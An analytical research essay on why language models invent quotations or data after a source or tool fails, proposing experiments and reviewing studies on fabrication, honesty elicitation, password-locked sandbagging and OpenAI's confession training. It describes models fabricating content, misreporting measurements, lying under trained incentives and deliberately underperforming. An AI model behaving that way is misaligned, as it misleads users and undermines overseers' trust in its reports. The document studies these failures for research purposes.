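We can't tell from the printed Poilievre quotation how the AI tool came to produce it, and the same is true of most false source reports. The model may have assumed the source was available and guessed what it said, which is a *misjudgement*. It may have had a sign that the source was missing and reported on it anyway, which is *disregard*. Or it may have had the source and reproduced it wrongly, which is a *copying error*. Those who hold the difference-of-degree view expect misjudgement, while those who hold the difference-of-kind view allege disregard.

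A researcher who can run the model again can test these explanations, because they predict different results in several situations.

| What the researcher does | Misjudgement | Disregard | Copying error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the evidence of failure stronger | False reports fall steeply | False reports change little | Does not apply, because the source arrived |
| Samples the answer repeatedly | The contents usually vary | The contents usually vary | Most samples stay close to the source |
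| Asks in a fresh context whether the source was usable | Often "usable" | Usually "unusable" | "Usable", which is correct |
| Explicitly allows the model to admit failure | Little change | False reports fall, if the model had treated an answer as compulsory | Little change |

Repeated sampling helps identify copying errors, since a model with the text in its context will keep returning to roughly the same words. It does little to separate misjudgement from disregard. If two models each invent a quotation 86% of the time after an empty tool result, one through misjudgement and the other through disregard, each has a 45% chance of giving at least one reply without an invented quotation in four samples.

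In the fresh-context test, the researcher starts a new conversation, pastes in the request and the tool result, and asks the model whether the result contained readable text. The researcher must leave out the false quotation because the model might treat it as evidence that the file was readable.

The prediction about permission is the least certain. If a model quotes from a missing source because it treats the request as binding, a sentence permitting it to say the source is missing should help. If training has rewarded it for faking, permission may change very little.

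### Why changing the prompt is not enough

Most experiments change the prompt because that is easy to do. But a new prompt can alter both the model's estimate of whether the source is available and its tendency to report on a source it classifies as missing. If false reports become less frequent, the researcher doesn't know which changed.

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave thirteen models the same input and question and changed only the format of the answer. In one task, the models had to describe reactions to a social media post. They could see how many replies it had, but not the text of any reply. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 prose answers. When it had to fill in a form, it never invented a reaction if the form offered "insufficient evidence" as an option, but it invented one all 40 times if the form required a value and had no such option.

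This looks like disregard, because the input stayed the same and the prose answers show that GPT-5.5 could recognise that the replies were missing. But a required field for the mood of the replies suggests that whoever designed the form had replies to describe, so the format could also have raised the model's estimate of how likely it was that replies existed.

Another of Usman's tasks makes that less likely. It used support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed, and the form had required fields for the customer's mood and a quotation. GPT-5.5 filled in a mood on all 20 forms, but it never invented a quotation and wrote that none was available. A model that treated a transcript as available would have had no reason to write that. The mood is still a doubtful example of a false source report, because the model could have guessed it from details on the ticket, such as a high priority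 and three earlier contacts.

The results for the open-weight models are harder to interpret. All nine invented reactions in 60% to 100% of cases even when the form offered "insufficient evidence" as an answer. They may have failed to detect that the replies were missing, or they may have learned to fill in every field regardless of the evidence. Usman favours something like the second explanation, because five of the models chose "insufficient evidence" only when rating how controversial the post was, never when describing the replies.

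The same kind of prompt can also have opposite effects on different models. The LessWrong user with the scanned PDF found that insisting produced more inventions. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a user who insisted on a claim made gpt-oss abstain more often, by 41 percentage points when the evidence was neutral, while Gemma's abstention rate barely changed. The paper acknowledges that its design cannot separate the effect of the user's pressure from that of the request to confirm a claim, because the speaker and the wording changed together.

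Experiments that also vary the evidence are more informative. Kaynar and colleagues kept the tool and the point of failure fixed and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8% after a valid but empty result and 16.0% after an explicit denial. For DeepSeek-V4, the rate fell from 25% with partial data to 0% with a denial, as the misjudgement explanation predicts. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell only from 37% to 33%. That small drop could be due to disregard, but a small model may also have failed to use the denial or made a mistake while looking for the data elsewhere.

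Kaynar and colleagues also added an instruction to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. With this instruction, fabrication fell from 15% to 6% in cases where the system denied permission to read a file, but went from 38% to 40% in cases where a tool returned degraded data without reporting a problem. An instruction to be honest seems to help only when the agent has noticed a problem. Some false reports after explicit errors look like disregard, and most of those after degraded data look like misjudgement, so one explanation may not cover every case even within one experiment.

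### Varying the evidence and the reward separately

A better experiment would vary the reward during training and the evidence at test time. Researchers would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, including some with a missing source. Graders for one copy would check every quotation and give credit for admitting a failure, while graders for the other would never open the source and would reward any convincing answer. Researchers would then give both copies the same request about an unreadable file, following an empty result, an error message, or a plain statement that the file contains no text.

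Promising a reward in the prompt would be much easier, but it may not work. *Artificial Effort* (2026) told models that they would earn money for each correct answer. Average accuracy across 23 models stayed between 68.1% and 68.6%, with or without the promise. Accuracy is not the same as candour, and the models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more when the question stated a penalty. Still, a reward stated in the prompt is a poor substitute for one used to train the model.

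The figures below are invented to show what the experiment could reveal. For the copy trained with checks, they use the same odds and probabilities as the earlier file example, and they treat a plain statement as a million times more likely if the source is missing. The copy trained without checks could quote in 60% of cases where it takes the source to be missing, instead of 2%, which would be disregard. Or training without checks could multiply the model's odds of "available" by 20, which would be misjudgement.

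| Evidence of failure | Trained with checks | Trained without checks: disregard | Trained without checks: misjudgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty result | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Error message | 10% | 63% | 60% |
| Plain statement that the file contains no text | 2% | 60% | 2% |

Each figure is the chance of an invented quotation. Results with the error message would show that the reward matters but not how it works, because 63% and 60% would be very hard to tell apart in practice. Results with the plain statement would separate the explanations. If false quotations nearly disappear in both copies, the reward had made the model overestimate the chance that it had the source, which favours a difference of degree. If the copy trained without checks still quotes the file in most runs, it is doing so despite strong evidence that the file is missing, which favours a difference of kind.

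The second pattern would still need two checks. The model might have failed to process the plain statement, so researchers should ask it in a fresh context what the statement said. They should also ask both copies to summarise books that don't exist, with equally strong hints that the books are imaginary. If the copy trained without checks invents summaries just as readily, then it disregards evidence in other tasks too, not only when it reports on sources. Some tests should include a readable file, to detect a copy that always claims failure.

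The closest published study, by Naboulsi, varied both the stage of training and the prompt. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the original base models, and the difference between these effects was 47.8 percentage points. Training therefore changes how a model responds to a prompt. But stages of training differ in much more than the reward, and Naboulsi did not vary the strength of the evidence that a source was missing. The models almost never abstained when the prompt permitted it.

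### What an answer in a fresh context is worth

Few researchers can retrain a model, but anyone with access to one can ask it in a fresh context whether a source was usable. The evidence from this test is easy to overstate, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose that the model answers "unusable" with probability 0.9 if the false report came from disregard and 0.4 if it came from misjudgement. The test is run three times and gives "unusable" each time. If the results are independent, they favour disregard by

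(0.9 / 0.4)³ ≈ 11.4

or about 11 to 1. Someone who began with even odds would now put about 92% on disregard. Someone who began with odds of 10 to 1 against it would be close to even.

However, three answers about the same tool result are not independent. Some results contain an obvious clue, such as a page count of zero, which the model will probably notice every time. Suppose that, under misjudgement, the model answers "unusable" with probability 0.7 for the half of results that contain such a clue and 0.1 for the other half. The average is still 0.4, but the chance of three "unusable" answers in a row rises from 0.064 to 0.172. If the probability under disregard stays at 0.9 each time, the evidence for disregard falls to about 4 to 1. If the first answer determines the other two, the evidence is only 2.25 to 1, however often the researcher repeats the question.

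A model that says, when asked, that a tool result is unusable may not have known this while writing the quotation. The question directs it to the result, which it may have barely used before. The 0.4 in the example allows for this, but nobody has measured the real figure for false source reports, and it is probably higher for more capable models. At 0.8, three independent answers of "unusable" would favour disregard by only 1.4 to 1.

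Researchers could estimate that figure from failures that are probably misjudgements, such as those where false reports stop once the tool's output states the failure. This would still measure what the model can infer when asked. To measure what it represented while writing, they would need to look inside the network with probes or similar tools.

### Attributing errors to the prompt or the model

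Several existing methods could help, although their developers designed them for other problems. Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, propose a way to decide whether hallucinations come from the prompt or the model. Their *prompt sensitivity* is the average distance between a model's hallucination rate under each prompt and its mean rate over all n prompts:

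PS = (1/n) × Σ |Hᵢ − H̄|

*Model variability* is the same calculation across different models given one prompt. High prompt sensitivity with low model variability means that the prompt is the main cause of the hallucinations, while low prompt sensitivity with high model variability suggests that the model is.

In one study, researchers tested five open-weight models with five styles of prompt. Vague or misleading prompts gave a hallucination rate of 38.3%, compared with 18.1% for prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Llama 2 had a prompt sensitivity of 0.091 and a model variability of 0.045, so they attributed its errors mainly to the prompt. DeepSeek 67B scored 0.060 and 0.080, so they attributed its errors mainly to the model.

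These labels are weaker than they sound because the cutoffs are the medians of the five models. Adding other models to the comparison could change a model's category even if its behaviour stayed the same. The paper also reports model variability for each model, though it defines this measure by comparing several models. It gives hallucination rates for GPT-4 but lists GPT-4 among the models it did not evaluate.

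Even with perfect measurements, the method would not distinguish misjudgement from disregard. Suppose that rewording a request cuts a model's rate of invented quotations from 86% to 10%. With only those two prompts, the sensitivity is 0.38 whether the new wording revealed that the file was unreadable or allowed the model to admit it. The method has also not been properly tested on source reports. Some of the datasets include a text to summarise, so they can reveal misreported sources, but none of the tests removes the source.

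### Eliciting honesty

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) address what a model knows more directly in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*. They tested Anthropic models in five settings where the models make false statements despite evidence that they know the truth. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers a question correctly when the wording is neutral but wrongly when the user implies a harmful purpose. In three others, the researchers had trained the model to lie or to hide its abilities.

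On average, the models were honest in 27% of cases. Training them on honest replies to prompts that encourage deception raised this to 52%, and adding an instruction to be honest raised it to 65%. The training examples were unrelated to the test questions, so the models cannot have learned the answers from them. The improvement is therefore evidence that the models already knew the answers. The same approach could be used on invented quotations, but the test would also need to include files the model can read, because general honesty training might make it more cautious about those too.

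Wang and colleagues also asked models to judge their own statements. Showing a model a quoted transcript generally worked better than asking a follow-up question in the same conversation, which supports using a fresh context. The average ranking score was 0.82 (guessing would score 0.5), and it rose to 0.88 after honesty training and prompting. Methods that read or changed the model's activations did worse.

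A model's later admission can be unreliable, though. One model had learned to do worse at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. Researchers had it write the user's next message after each solution. These messages called 77% of the wrong solutions wrong, but also 40% of the correct ones, so such an admission was less than twice as likely after a wrong solution as after a correct one.

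In four of the five settings, sampling four replies to a prompt that asks for honesty produced at least one honest reply more often than sampling a single reply from the honesty-trained model did. Asking several times may therefore be an easy and useful check for someone who only wants to know whether a file was readable, though it gives little evidence about the cause of a false report.

Wang and colleagues' definition of a lie limits what their results can show here. They call a statement a lie if the model believes it to be false, even if temporary confusion kept the model from representing this while it wrote. *Telling FIBS* (2026) similarly accepts a model's answers to neutral questions as one ground for ascribing a belief to it. This kind of definition is suited to finding detectable falsehoods, but it counts some misjudgements as lies, along with cases where the model disregards the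 truth. None of the five settings involves an unreadable file or a failed tool. In the closest one, the prompt supplies facts that the model then contradicts under pressure, which resembles misreporting a source that the model has.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to report its own misbehaviour. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, another message asks it for a confession. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, states whether it followed them, and notes any doubts. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model is not penalised for admitting a fault.

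In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes a count after each sentence, although it writes in its reasoning that the counts may not be exact. The opening sentence, marked "(12)", has 11 words. In its confession, the model writes that it did not meet the requirement. These counts resemble a false source report because they present a measurement that the model apparently never made properly.

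Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. If that is a share of all replies, the share of misbehaviour the model failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. It would be 22% if the model misbehaved in a fifth of its replies, and 5.5% if it misbehaved in four fifths.

OpenAI attributes almost all missed confessions to genuine confusion, such as the model not realising that it had made a mistake. If that holds for source reports, a confession-trained model that invents a quotation and does not confess has probably misjudged the source. A confession would be weaker evidence of disregard, because the request makes the model look for faults it may have missed while writing. Confession training could also make a model better at noticing its failures, and its confessions would then be a poor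 guide to what an untrained model knew.

The tests covered hallucinations in general, but OpenAI reports no separate result for missing files or failed tools. Researchers could measure this by adding the confession request to an existing benchmark of tool failures and comparing the confession rate after error messages with the rate after empty results.
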